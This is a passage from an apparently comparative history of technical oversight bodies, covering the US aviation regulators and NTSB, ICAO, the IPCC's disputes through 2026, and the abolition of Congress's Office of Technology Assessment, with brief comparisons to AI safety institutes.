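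Two months after the reorganisation, a plane crashed in Virginia and killed all 25 people aboard, ending a 17-month run without a death on domestic airlines. Pilots and airline operators blamed the reorganisation for this and later crashes. According to Time's *Transport*, the CAB's own report on a crash near Salt Lake City that November supported them. The radio beam that guided pilots through cloud had been faulty for nearly three hours, and none of the four operators responsible for checking it had noticed. One of them had overslept and arrived five hours late, and he didn't know which part of the beam pilots used in bad weather.

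These failures were serious, but they seem to have resulted more from poor training than from reorganisation. The report also shows that the CAB was willing to expose failings by government staff, even though it was less independent than the Air Safety Board had been.

### The Grand Canyon collision

The CAA stayed in the Commerce Department for 18 years. According to Time's *Aviation*, its nine administrators served 24 months on average, and none had enough political support to keep up with the growth of flying. One resigned amid criticism in December 1955, and his successor died the following September. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, while the agency's budgets had been flat or falling.

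On the morning of 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 took off from Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA pilot asked to climb to 21,000 feet. Controllers refused because the United plane was at that height, but they allowed him to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. This put him at 21,000 feet under visual flight rules, which made each crew responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Controllers knew that both planes expected to cross the same line over the desert at 10:31, but no rule required them to warn anyone. The planes collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people aboard died.

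The CAB concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but it could not establish why. The system had relied on them to spot each other in airspace with no radar coverage, at speeds that left only seconds to react. The United States had 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, according to the FAA (2022).

The collision sped up reforms that had already begun. The Senate had held hearings that spring on whether the Commerce Department was neglecting the CAA, and President Eisenhower had already asked Edward Curtis, an Eastman Kodak executive and former general, to study the country's aviation needs. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* presents the outcome as the orderly process the president wanted, in which studies came before laws. But the money arrived much faster than the studies. The CAA's funds for airway facilities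 rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957.

Curtis warned in May 1957 of "a crisis in the making" and recommended a single independent agency for civil and military air traffic. Congress set up a temporary board to modernise the airways that August. Pilots could still choose to fly without a controller's help in good weather, and two more collisions between airliners and military jets followed in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the Federal Aviation Agency the day after the second collision. Eisenhower signed it in August 1958.

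The new agency took over the power to write safety rules from the CAB and gained authority over airspace that the military had largely managed for itself. It kept the CAA's regional structure, and the CAA's last administrator, James Pyle, became its deputy head. It also kept a duty to promote aviation, which its predecessors had held since 1926. Its first head, Elwood Quesada, was a retired general with strong backing from Eisenhower.

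The reorganisation did not stop collisions. In December 1960, two airliners collided over New York City, killing everyone aboard and several people on the ground. One crew had not reported a broken navigation radio and had flown past the point where controllers had told them to hold. The FAA responded by requiring pilots to report such faults and by setting a speed limit near airports. Unlike the Bureau of Air Commerce, the FAA had the staff and powers to act quickly.

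### Why investigators became independent

Members of Congress argued in the 1930s that the Bureau of Air Commerce was too close to airlines and manufacturers to investigate accidents fairly. Its employees also promoted the industry whose crashes they investigated. (Congress later split the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict.) Separating promotion from regulation would not have been enough to ensure fair investigations, because a regulator that investigates accidents still has to decide whether its own rules or inspections were at fault.

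The 1940 arrangement had this flaw because the CAB both wrote the safety rules and judged whether they had failed. The 1958 law removed the conflict by giving rulemaking to the FAA. In 1967 the CAB's investigators moved to the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board was part of the new Transportation Department for administrative support but acted independently, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Congress took it out of the department in 1975.

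The NTSB can demand evidence and publish its conclusions, but it cannot change a rule or ground an aircraft. The AI institutes lack even the right to demand evidence. The NTSB relies on the FAA to act on its recommendations, and the FAA sometimes ignores them or acts too slowly. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario. The crew managed to land, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA's head agreed informally with the manufacturer that it would fix the door voluntarily, so the FAA issued no binding order. In March 1974, a door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The Washington Monthly later used the case to illustrate what it called the "blood-on-the-runway" approach to safety, in which regulators act only after a disaster creates political pressure.

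One conflict of interest remains at the FAA, which both runs and regulates air traffic control. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA’s air traffic control safety conflict* quotes a 1993 NTSB finding that the FAA had "allowed itself to shortchange safety" in ways it would not tolerate in an airline. The foundation has long campaigned to move air traffic control out of the FAA, but the quoted criticism came from government investigators.

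### How much safer flying became

Deaths per boarding is the best measure of an airline passenger's risk. Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a rate per mile makes long flights look safer than short ones. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT published worldwide figures in 2024.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
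| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 97 percent over half a century, roughly halving each decade at first and then falling faster. Comparable figures for the earlier American agencies are harder to find. A Senate investigator told the Copeland committee that flying had become five times safer since 1927. However, he credited the airlines, and *Time*'s report does not give the measure he used.

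Much of this improvement came from better equipment. Jet engines fail much less often than piston engines, radar lets controllers see aircraft that pilots cannot, and crews can practise emergencies in simulators without risking a plane.

But regulators also decided when some equipment became compulsory. In the 1970s the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and Congress later required collision-warning systems. Sometimes regulators had to wait for the technology. The CAB required flight recorders in 1941 but withdrew the rule in 1944 because of wartime shortages. It tried again in 1947, found that no reliable recorder was available, and withdrew that rule too. A requirement adopted in 1957 lasted.

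Private flying provides a rough comparison, because the FAA oversees it much less strictly. According to Aviation Safety, the fatal accident rate for general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, fell from 3.50 per 100,000 flight hours in 1959 to 1.05 in 2013. That 70 percent fall is much smaller than the airlines'. Stricter regulation could explain the difference, but so could the airlines' jets, second pilots and larger budgets.

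Differences between countries are more informative. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–22 the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest. Airlines in both fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design cannot account for most of the gap. Oversight and training probably matter a great deal, although richer countries also have better airports and maintenance.

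Frequent changes of leadership did not prevent good safety results. Kraus (2023), in *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, an official history of the FAA under President Carter, notes that the agency had three administrators under the previous administration. In 1980 the major American airlines completed their first calendar year without a fatal accident in scheduled service. That result may have been luck, but the long decline in risk continued afterwards.

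### The dual mandate and the 737 MAX

Congress reconsidered the FAA's duty to promote aviation after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people. Officials had publicly defended the airline's safety, although FAA staff had suggested in February that the agency re-examine the airline's certification. That October Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's objectives and made safety the highest priority. The law still directs the agency to encourage and develop civil aviation, so the change weakened its dual mandate to promote and regulate the industry but did not end it.

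The FAA and its predecessors have always relied on outsiders to do some of their checking, which was another source of conflict, older and harder to remove. The Aeronautics Branch used private doctors to examine pilots from 1927 and let engine makers run their own endurance tests from 1933. In 1940 the CAA began appointing private flight examiners. A system introduced in 2005 let large manufacturers choose and manage the employees who certified designs on the FAA's behalf. By the late 2010s Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

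Delegating checks to manufacturers makes sense because they know their own aircraft best, and an agency that tried to check everything itself would need a vast staff. But delegation works only if the regulator understands enough to recognise what it must check itself. In 1980, after an engine fell off a DC-10 in Chicago and 273 people died, an expert panel warned that the FAA's technical knowledge was falling behind the industry's.

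Boeing's 737 MAX showed how delegation could fail. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and relied on two kinds of sensor data. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not fully understand how powerful it had become.

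On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The crew could not keep the nose up, and 189 people died. The FAA told pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. In March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other major regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

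A House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about MCAS and withheld important information from the FAA and pilots. It also found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not told the agency, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. An international panel of regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The 1996 change of mandate had not given the agency the staff or information it needed.

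The law that followed in December 2020 still let the FAA delegate decisions to manufacturers' employees, but it gave the agency the power to approve each of those employees and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine new and unusual ones before it delegates any decision about them.

### The FAA after the reforms

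In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had failed to replace four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, but in June 2025 also criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated faults in the company's record-keeping. By October 2025 the FAA had raised the cap to 42 and again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some of its planes.

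In January 2025, a different failure killed 67 people when an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. Wise (2025), in *American Airlines Plane Crash Ends U.S. Aviation's Safety Streak*, compares the collision with the last such disaster, the 2009 crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo. The NTSB soon found that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times near the airport since October 2021. The FAA had these data but had not moved the helicopter route. As with the DC-10, the response to the warnings came only after people had died.

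### From the interwar commission to ICAO

International aviation regulation also continued after its first institution was replaced. The Paris Convention of 1919 created the International Commission for Air Navigation, which began work in 1922. The commission could change its technical rules by a three-quarters vote, and the changes bound all its members. But the United States never ratified the convention, and Germany and the Soviet Union stayed out, so the commission never became a global regulator.

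Governments replaced the International Commission for Air Navigation with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which they agreed to create at Chicago in 1944 and which formally began work in 1947. The commission's secretary general, Albert Roper, became ICAO's first secretary general, and ICAO used the commission's technical rules as a starting point for its own. ICAO had less power over its members than the commission did, because a state can opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ. But it attracted far more members and now has 193.

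For almost fifty years, ICAO had no regular way to check whether governments followed its standards. It started voluntary audits in 1996 and made them compulsory for all members in 1999. Auditors examine whether a state has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for investigating accidents. The results were largely confidential until governments agreed in 2006 to make more of them public.

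ICAO cannot fine a state that fails an audit or stop its airlines from flying. Other governments can keep those airlines out. The FAA has assessed foreign regulators since 1992 and bars airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home regulator falls short. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

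## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: scientific advice under political pressure

Governments ask the IPCC what scientists know about climate change, and volunteers answer by assessing studies that other people have published. Unlike ICAO, the IPCC does not set standards or audit anyone.

### From outline to summary

The panel's members are governments. According to *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, 194 governments agree on the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate authors. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. The work is unpaid but very large in scale. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* counts more than 830 lead authors and review editors for the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014,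 and about 2,000 expert reviewers who submitted over 140,000 comments.

Experts review the first draft of a report, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the authors in the room to object if a sentence goes beyond the evidence. They accept the full report as a whole, without debating its wording.

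Most of the politics is therefore about the summary, which is the part most people read. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes what each side wants from it. Oil producers want to stress the uncertainties, while small island states want to stress the dangers. Developing countries point to past emissions, most of which came from rich countries, and rich countries point to future ones. These points can all be true at once, so the bargaining changes the summary's emphasis more than its facts. It also produces cautious, heavily qualified sentences.

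### Why governments wanted their own panel

In 1985 scientists at a workshop in Villach, Austria, agreed that the next century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme and had just helped negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer, wanted another one for the climate. In July 1986 his agency set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases with the World Meteorological Organization and an international council of scientists.

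The advisory group had excellent scientists, but it did not have to report to any government and had no budget. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group who later became the IPCC's first chair, told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". Pearce and Mahony (2023) add that it was arguably too far from policymaking to have any effect. The group last met in 1990.

The idea of a panel of governments came largely from the US government, whose agencies disagreed about Tolba's treaty. The Energy Department, which had a rival assessment of its own, objected that government officials had not written the Villach report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first, and the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. An intergovernmental assessment offered something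 to each of them because it put official experts in charge, postponed action and made an eventual treaty easier to negotiate. The World Meteorological Organization endorsed the plan in mid-1987, a year before the hot American summer that people often credit with creating the IPCC.

This history supports a cynical reading. Hughes reports that the political scientist Peter Haas sees the IPCC as governments' attempt to take back control from scientists and from diplomacy that had moved too fast. *Origin and Design*, a chapter in the same book as Hughes's, also notes that the arrangement gave policymakers a direct way to influence the panel.

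But the same arrangement gave governments a reason to trust the results. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the later treaty talks, told Agrawala that taking part in the panel had educated many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate. The scientists at Villach had spoken only for themselves, and most came from rich countries. Government control was also the IPCC's main advantage over the advisory group, though an observer in 1988 could reasonably have listed it as the panel's worst weakness.

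### The first report and the loss of the treaty talks

The IPCC first met in November 1988. Britain chaired the working group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts, and the United States the one on responses. The third group, whose job included considering possible elements of a climate treaty, soon filled up with lawyers and negotiators.

The panel had no formal rules on peer review for its first assessment. The science group organised a review much like a journal's, but with many more reviewers. Western scientists worried about how the Soviet chair was running the impacts group, so the panel's leaders pressed the group to consult more widely. They did not ask the third group for a scientific review. When governments met in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 to approve the assessment, the session ran a day late and finished at four in the morning. A British diplomat recalled delegates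 crowding onto the podium to shout at each other.

They did approve it. The report projected that if emissions continued as usual, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C). It also said scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the human contribution beyond doubt.

That December the UN General Assembly set up a separate committee to negotiate the climate treaty. The IPCC lost one of its most important tasks about two years after it opened. Developing countries had pushed for the change because rich countries dominated the panel. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had attended the panel's first session.

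This mandate shift probably did the panel good, even though it looked like a demotion. People who assess the science while also drafting a treaty have an obvious reason to slant their assessment, and after 1990 critics could less easily accuse the panel of doing so. The negotiators also still needed the panel, which produced an updated report for them in 1992, the year governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). It is impossible to be sure that the change helped, since no similar panel kept both tasks for comparison.

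The IPCC meanwhile worked to broaden its membership. It spent almost half of its small budget on travel for experts from developing countries, and by 1995 the number of non-OECD countries at its sessions had risen to 98. In 1993 it adopted formal review rules for all three working groups.

The rules let authors decide how to handle reviewers' comments, and this caused trouble twice in 1995. The first dispute was over a chapter on the costs of climate change, which valued a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Economists derive such figures from what people can pay to reduce a risk, so the figures are lower where people are poorer, but many governments found the result offensive. In July 1995 they refused to approve the working group's report, which had never happened before. Agrawala thinks closer supervision of how the authors handled the comments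 could have prevented the dispute.

### The dispute over Chapter 8

The second dispute was about whether humans were already changing the climate. Chapter 8 of the 1995 science report, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reviewed the evidence. Several of the studies compared observed temperature changes with the patterns that climate models predicted for different causes. A brighter sun, for example, would tend to warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower part and cool the stratosphere above it. The observations increasingly resembled the pattern predicted for human causes.

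Governments met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary. Over objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, they agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

In the Wall Street Journal on 12 June 1996, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of changing or deleting more than 15 passages of Chapter 8 after scientists had accepted the text. The missing sentences included a statement that none of the studies showed clear evidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed changes. Seitz called it the worst corruption of peer review he had ever seen. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for fossil fuel companies and other industries, had been circulating a similar charge for weeks.

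Seitz was right that the chapter had changed late. Santer revised it after the Madrid meeting, and nobody sent the new version back to the reviewers. He cut a closing summary, which most other chapters did not have, and reworded other passages.

It is unclear whether this broke the rules. Governments had to approve only the summary line by line. Authors were expected to revise their chapters in response to comments, but the rules set no clear deadline for doing so. In a letter two weeks before the Madrid meeting, the US State Department had asked the panel not to finalise the chapters until after the meeting, and to have the authors modify them in light of the discussion. Critics took the letter as proof of political interference, but since it did not specify what the changes should be, it could equally have been a request to follow the normal procedure.

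Santer and about 40 other scientists replied in the same newspaper on 25 June. They wrote that the changes responded to comments from governments and scientists, as the panel's procedures required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. They also pointed out that Seitz had not taken part in the assessment. Bolin and John Houghton, who led the science group, publicly supported them.

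The authors had the stronger case. Seitz showed that the text had changed but not that anyone had hidden evidence, and the most important sentence, on the "discernible" human influence, had gone through the full approval process in Madrid. Later assessments, with more data, supported the chapter's conclusion with growing confidence, and the 2021 report called human influence on warming unequivocal. The procedure was still flawed, because it let authors make important changes after the last review.

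The panel tightened that procedure in 1999. Each chapter now has review editors, who check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments. After governments accept a report, authors may make only minor editorial changes and those needed to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary. The quarrel over the value of a life probably also contributed to the change, since Agrawala reports that it had already led the panel to discuss editorial boards in 1997.

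### A new chair in 2002

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at the World Bank, succeeded Bolin in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. In April 2002 Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist backed by the Bush administration, beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

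The memo shows what the company wanted, but not that the company caused the result. Many developing countries had their own reason to vote for Pachauri, because the panel had never had a chair from the developing world.

If replacing Watson with Pachauri was meant to make the panel milder, it failed. The 2007 assessment, the first under Pachauri, was firmer than Watson's. It called warming unequivocal and put the probability that humans had caused most of the recent warming above 90 percent. The IPCC shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. A chair can do little to change the findings of hundreds of authors whom he does not employ. The director of an AI institute with a hundred staff has much more influence over what it studies and publishes, so losing a director matters more.

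### The Himalayan glaciers and the 2010 review

The 2007 report on impacts also contained the panel's best-known mistake, a claim that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of them are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine's account of one scientist's views. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left it in and the review editors, the safeguard added in 1999, did not stop them.

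The error was on one page of a report of almost a thousand pages, and the summary did not repeat it. But Pachauri had dismissed as "voodoo science" an Indian government study that contradicted the claim, and the panel did not withdraw the claim until January 2010.

In March Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the panel worked, and the council published its report that August. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) points out that the report judged the panel's procedures and not its scientific conclusions, so it can't be used as evidence that the science was right.

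The reviewers thought the process had been successful overall but that its management had not kept up with its size. They recommended an executive committee to act between annual sessions, a conflict-of-interest policy, a one-term limit for the chair and more authority for review editors. They also criticised the 2007 impacts summary for expressing high confidence in statements too vague to be wrong.

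Governments adopted most of these proposals over the next two years, including the executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. They did not accept the proposal to put independent outsiders on the committee. No later mistake has caused a comparable scandal, which is mildly encouraging, although the panel has published only two full assessments since then.

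The NRC and the aviation regulators reformed mainly after accidents, and the IPCC mainly after embarrassing newspaper coverage, which is a much less harmful way to learn. When a body publishes its reasoning, hostile readers can check it.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the United States, which had done the most to design the IPCC, missed one of the panel's sessions for the first time. NASA ended its contract to support the working group on limiting climate change and abolished the post of chief scientist, which the group's American co-chair held. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced in a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), that the country would leave the panel, the UNFCCC and dozens of other bodies.

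The IPCC has no formal exit procedure because it is not a treaty. A government leaves by staying away, nominating nobody and paying nothing. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calculates that the United States has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, some $67 million. It also counts 55 authors from American institutions on the three main reports of the seventh assessment, now in preparation. They joined through channels other than the US government, and universities and charities are helping to pay their travel costs. The panel could continue without its largest funder, whereas the US center, which belongs to a single government, stopped publishing evaluations.

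The sums are small. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the panel's annual budget at about $9 million and the gap left by the United States at $2 million, which five or six countries could fill. Others stepped in when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017. This time nobody has stepped in, and the money could run out by 2028, according to Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific*. A panel official told delegates at the UN climate talks in Bonn that by mid-2026 it had received only 19 percent of that year's approved budget, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

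A dispute over dates has held up the panel more. In late 2028 governments will complete their second "global stocktake" of progress under the Paris Agreement. Most rich countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out the options that delegates discussed in October. Under every option, the science report would appear in April or May 2028. The first group of countries wants the remaining two reports a few months later, and the second wants them between April and July 2029.

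The countries that want more time say a rushed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from developing countries, who have fewer people to review drafts. The IPCC has had this real problem since 1988. India also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, too early for at least two of the reports on any schedule still thought feasible. But many of the poorest countries, which the longer timetable should help most, prefer the shorter one. A major oil exporter has an obvious interest in keeping the reports out of the stocktake. Nobody outside the delegations can tell how much each reason influences the countries' positions.

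By October 2026 governments had failed to agree on the timetable at six sessions in a row. The first was in early 2024, so the dispute began before the American withdrawal. It threatened the panel itself once governments began to reject budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had.

Jim Skea, the panel's chair, said in April that he felt no "existential angst" about its finances, but by December he was calling the situation existential. At an online session that month, the panel approved a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief. More than 30 African governments had warned that poor connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. In a press release,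 the panel welcomed the deal as a sign of resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, told *Le Figaro* that the release was "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions (quoted by Carbon Brief).

The need for consensus is part of the difficulty. In 1997 Agrawala suggested that a large majority should be enough to approve summaries, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest. Governments have kept the consensus rule, which helps explain why they later find the reports hard to disown. A majority vote might have settled the timetable, but several large countries wanted a slower one, and the IPCC might have lost some of them.

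### Accuracy, authority and emissions

The panel's projections have been good. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 global temperature projections made since 1970, including those in early IPCC reports, and found that 10 matched the observed warming. After they allowed for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, 14 matched.

The adjustment is fair because a projection has two parts:

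projected warming = heating from the assumed emissions × warming per unit of heating.

A warming forecast depends on future emissions and on how the climate responds to them. Climate scientists are responsible for estimating the response, but emissions depend on what people do. The 1990 report's central estimate of 0.3°C per decade was too high. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade. Much of the error came from the report's assumptions about emissions. Methane emissions grew less than it had assumed, and the ozone treaty kept emissions of gases that damage the ozone layer from growing as much as it had assumed.

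The panel has sometimes been too cautious. Its 2007 sea-level projections left out the possibility that ice sheets would begin to flow faster, because nobody could yet model it well. Requiring agreement among hundreds of authors and then every government probably makes such caution more likely. Too much caution is a worse fault in a body whose task is to warn than in an academic journal.

Governments accept the IPCC's authority to an unusual degree. *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a volume edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, calls it "the authoritative voice" on climate science. The 194 countries at the COP30 summit in November 2025 stressed how important its work was to the stocktake, according to the UN's climate chief (Carbon Brief). The three-year fight over the timetable is also a sign of authority, because governments would be unlikely to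 argue for so long about when to publish reports that nobody used. But Hulme told Inside Climate News that the unspoken assumptions that held the panel together may be weakening.

The panel's effect on emissions is much harder to find. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions rose by about a third. By the panel's figures, greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 were 54 percent higher than in 1990, the year of its first report. The COP31 summit in November 2026 ended without an overall decision because countries could not agree on a text that mentioned moving away from fossil fuels (allAfrica's *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia to Pick Up the Pieces* (2026)). Many of the same governments had praised the panel's work a year earlier.

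An accurate and trusted report reduces emissions only if it changes what governments decide and those decisions change what people burn. Governments can accept all its findings about the dangers and still disagree about who should pay. An accurate forecast can even be evidence that a report had little influence. If governments had reacted strongly to the 1990 report, emissions would have fallen far below its business-as-usual path, and its headline forecast would have looked badly wrong.

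Rising emissions do not prove that the panel failed either. Emissions might have risen faster without it, and Ripert's testimony suggests that the 1992 climate treaty would have been weaker or come later. Cheap solar panels and batteries have also slowed the growth of emissions. Governments subsidised both partly because of climate science, but nobody knows how much of the credit belongs to the IPCC rather than to the research it summarises. In his own book, *A history of the science and politics of climate change*, Bolin regrets the slow pace of action.

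## Abolished bodies, advisory bodies and the choice of comparison

The IAEA, the NRC, the FAA and the IPCC are well known partly because they lasted. A body that closed after ten years has no press office and attracts few historians. This survivorship bias can make early trouble look harmless when it is not.

### How missing failures distort the comparison

An invented example shows how the error works. Governments set up 100 technical bodies. Of the 40 that turn out well, 20 had early trouble, and of the 60 that turn out badly, 48 did. Then 42 of the bad ones close, nearly all of them bodies that had early trouble, and historians forget them.

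| Bodies counted | Start | Turned out well | Turned out badly | Share that turned out well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Troubled | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| All 100 | Calm | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| The 58 survivors | Troubled | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| The 58 survivors | Calm | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Among all 100 bodies, early trouble is a bad sign. Half of the good bodies and 80 percent of the bad ones had it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. Among the survivors, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.44, or about 1.1, so early trouble looks like a slightly good sign. If closures had been unrelated to early trouble, the ratio would have stayed at 0.63, but the base rate of good bodies among the survivors would still have been too high.

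Good bodies sometimes close, so the example's premise that they never do is false. A closure may reflect an election or a budget fight more than the quality of a body's work.

The earlier histories include some abolished bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, but successors took over most of their work. The four bodies below ended, failed or came close to closing. They were chosen for that reason, so they can show how such bodies get into danger but not how often this happens.

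### The Office of Technology Assessment's bad start

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on the likely effects of new technology. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces its creation mainly to rivalry with the White House, which had far more scientific advice than Congress did. In 1963 a senator complained that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress created the office in 1972 and it started work in earnest in early 1974.

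The OTA had more formal power than the UK institute or the US center. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, executive agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. But the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it depended on other people's data.

The board consisted of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. A council of outside experts was supposed to advise on what to study. The board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle an argument in a subcommittee he led, and the board approved it without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1976. He complained that the office had become preoccupied with trivial studies and was neglecting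 its main job of giving Congress early warning.

The summer of 1977 was worse. *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977) reports that the first director, Emilio Daddario, announced his resignation, and a newspaper columnist claimed Kennedy had forced him out to take over the office. Within a week the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, saying Kennedy and his allies dominated it. In July Congress gave the office just over $7 million, about $1.6 million less than it had requested, and told it to reduce its staff.

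Norman did not believe all of this. Daddario had long said he would stay only until the office was running, and conservative Republicans disliked Kennedy anyway. But most of the senators on the board had placed their own aides in the supposedly non-partisan office. The office had also produced more than 40 reports, and no one had properly checked whether they were good or had influenced anything.

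Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, tried to make the office more independent by drawing up his own list of topics. Congress disliked this, and he left after about a year. Within six years the OTA had lost two directors, part of its requested budget and the trust of several Republicans. Its early years were at least as turbulent as the US center's have been.

### Why Congress closed a respected office

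John Gibbons, a physicist, took over the office in 1979 and led it for 14 years. He ended the cost overruns and surveyed committees each year about what they needed. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the office of exposing secrets in a critical study of missile defence, but Kunkle reports that the charge did not hold up. By 1991 a joint study by two Washington think tanks found that both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions on policy. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes the joint study in its account of the office's closure.

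The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), admitted that it had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. A proposal to move most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service, with about a third less money, did not become law. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, whose funding ended in February 1996. The office's budget had peaked at about $21 million a year, and the Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic".

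Several explanations for the OTA's abolition fit the facts. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, thought the OTA had a less formal place in lawmaking than its sister agencies. Congress could pass any bill without an OTA report. The reports often took 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, and they remembered the missile defence study.

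Kunkle adds that the OTA's responsiveness made it look replaceable. Peterson had sought independence for the office, and it nearly closed. Gibbons saved it by answering the questions committees asked and avoiding controversy, but this made it look more like Congress's other research services.

The early quarrels over the OTA were a better guide to its vulnerability than to the quality of its work. In 1972 a Republican opponent asked why the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could not do the work, and critics repeated the question until 1995. An observer in 1977 could have correctly forecast that Congress would one day close the office, but would have been wrong to expect poor work, since its best years came after the quarrels.

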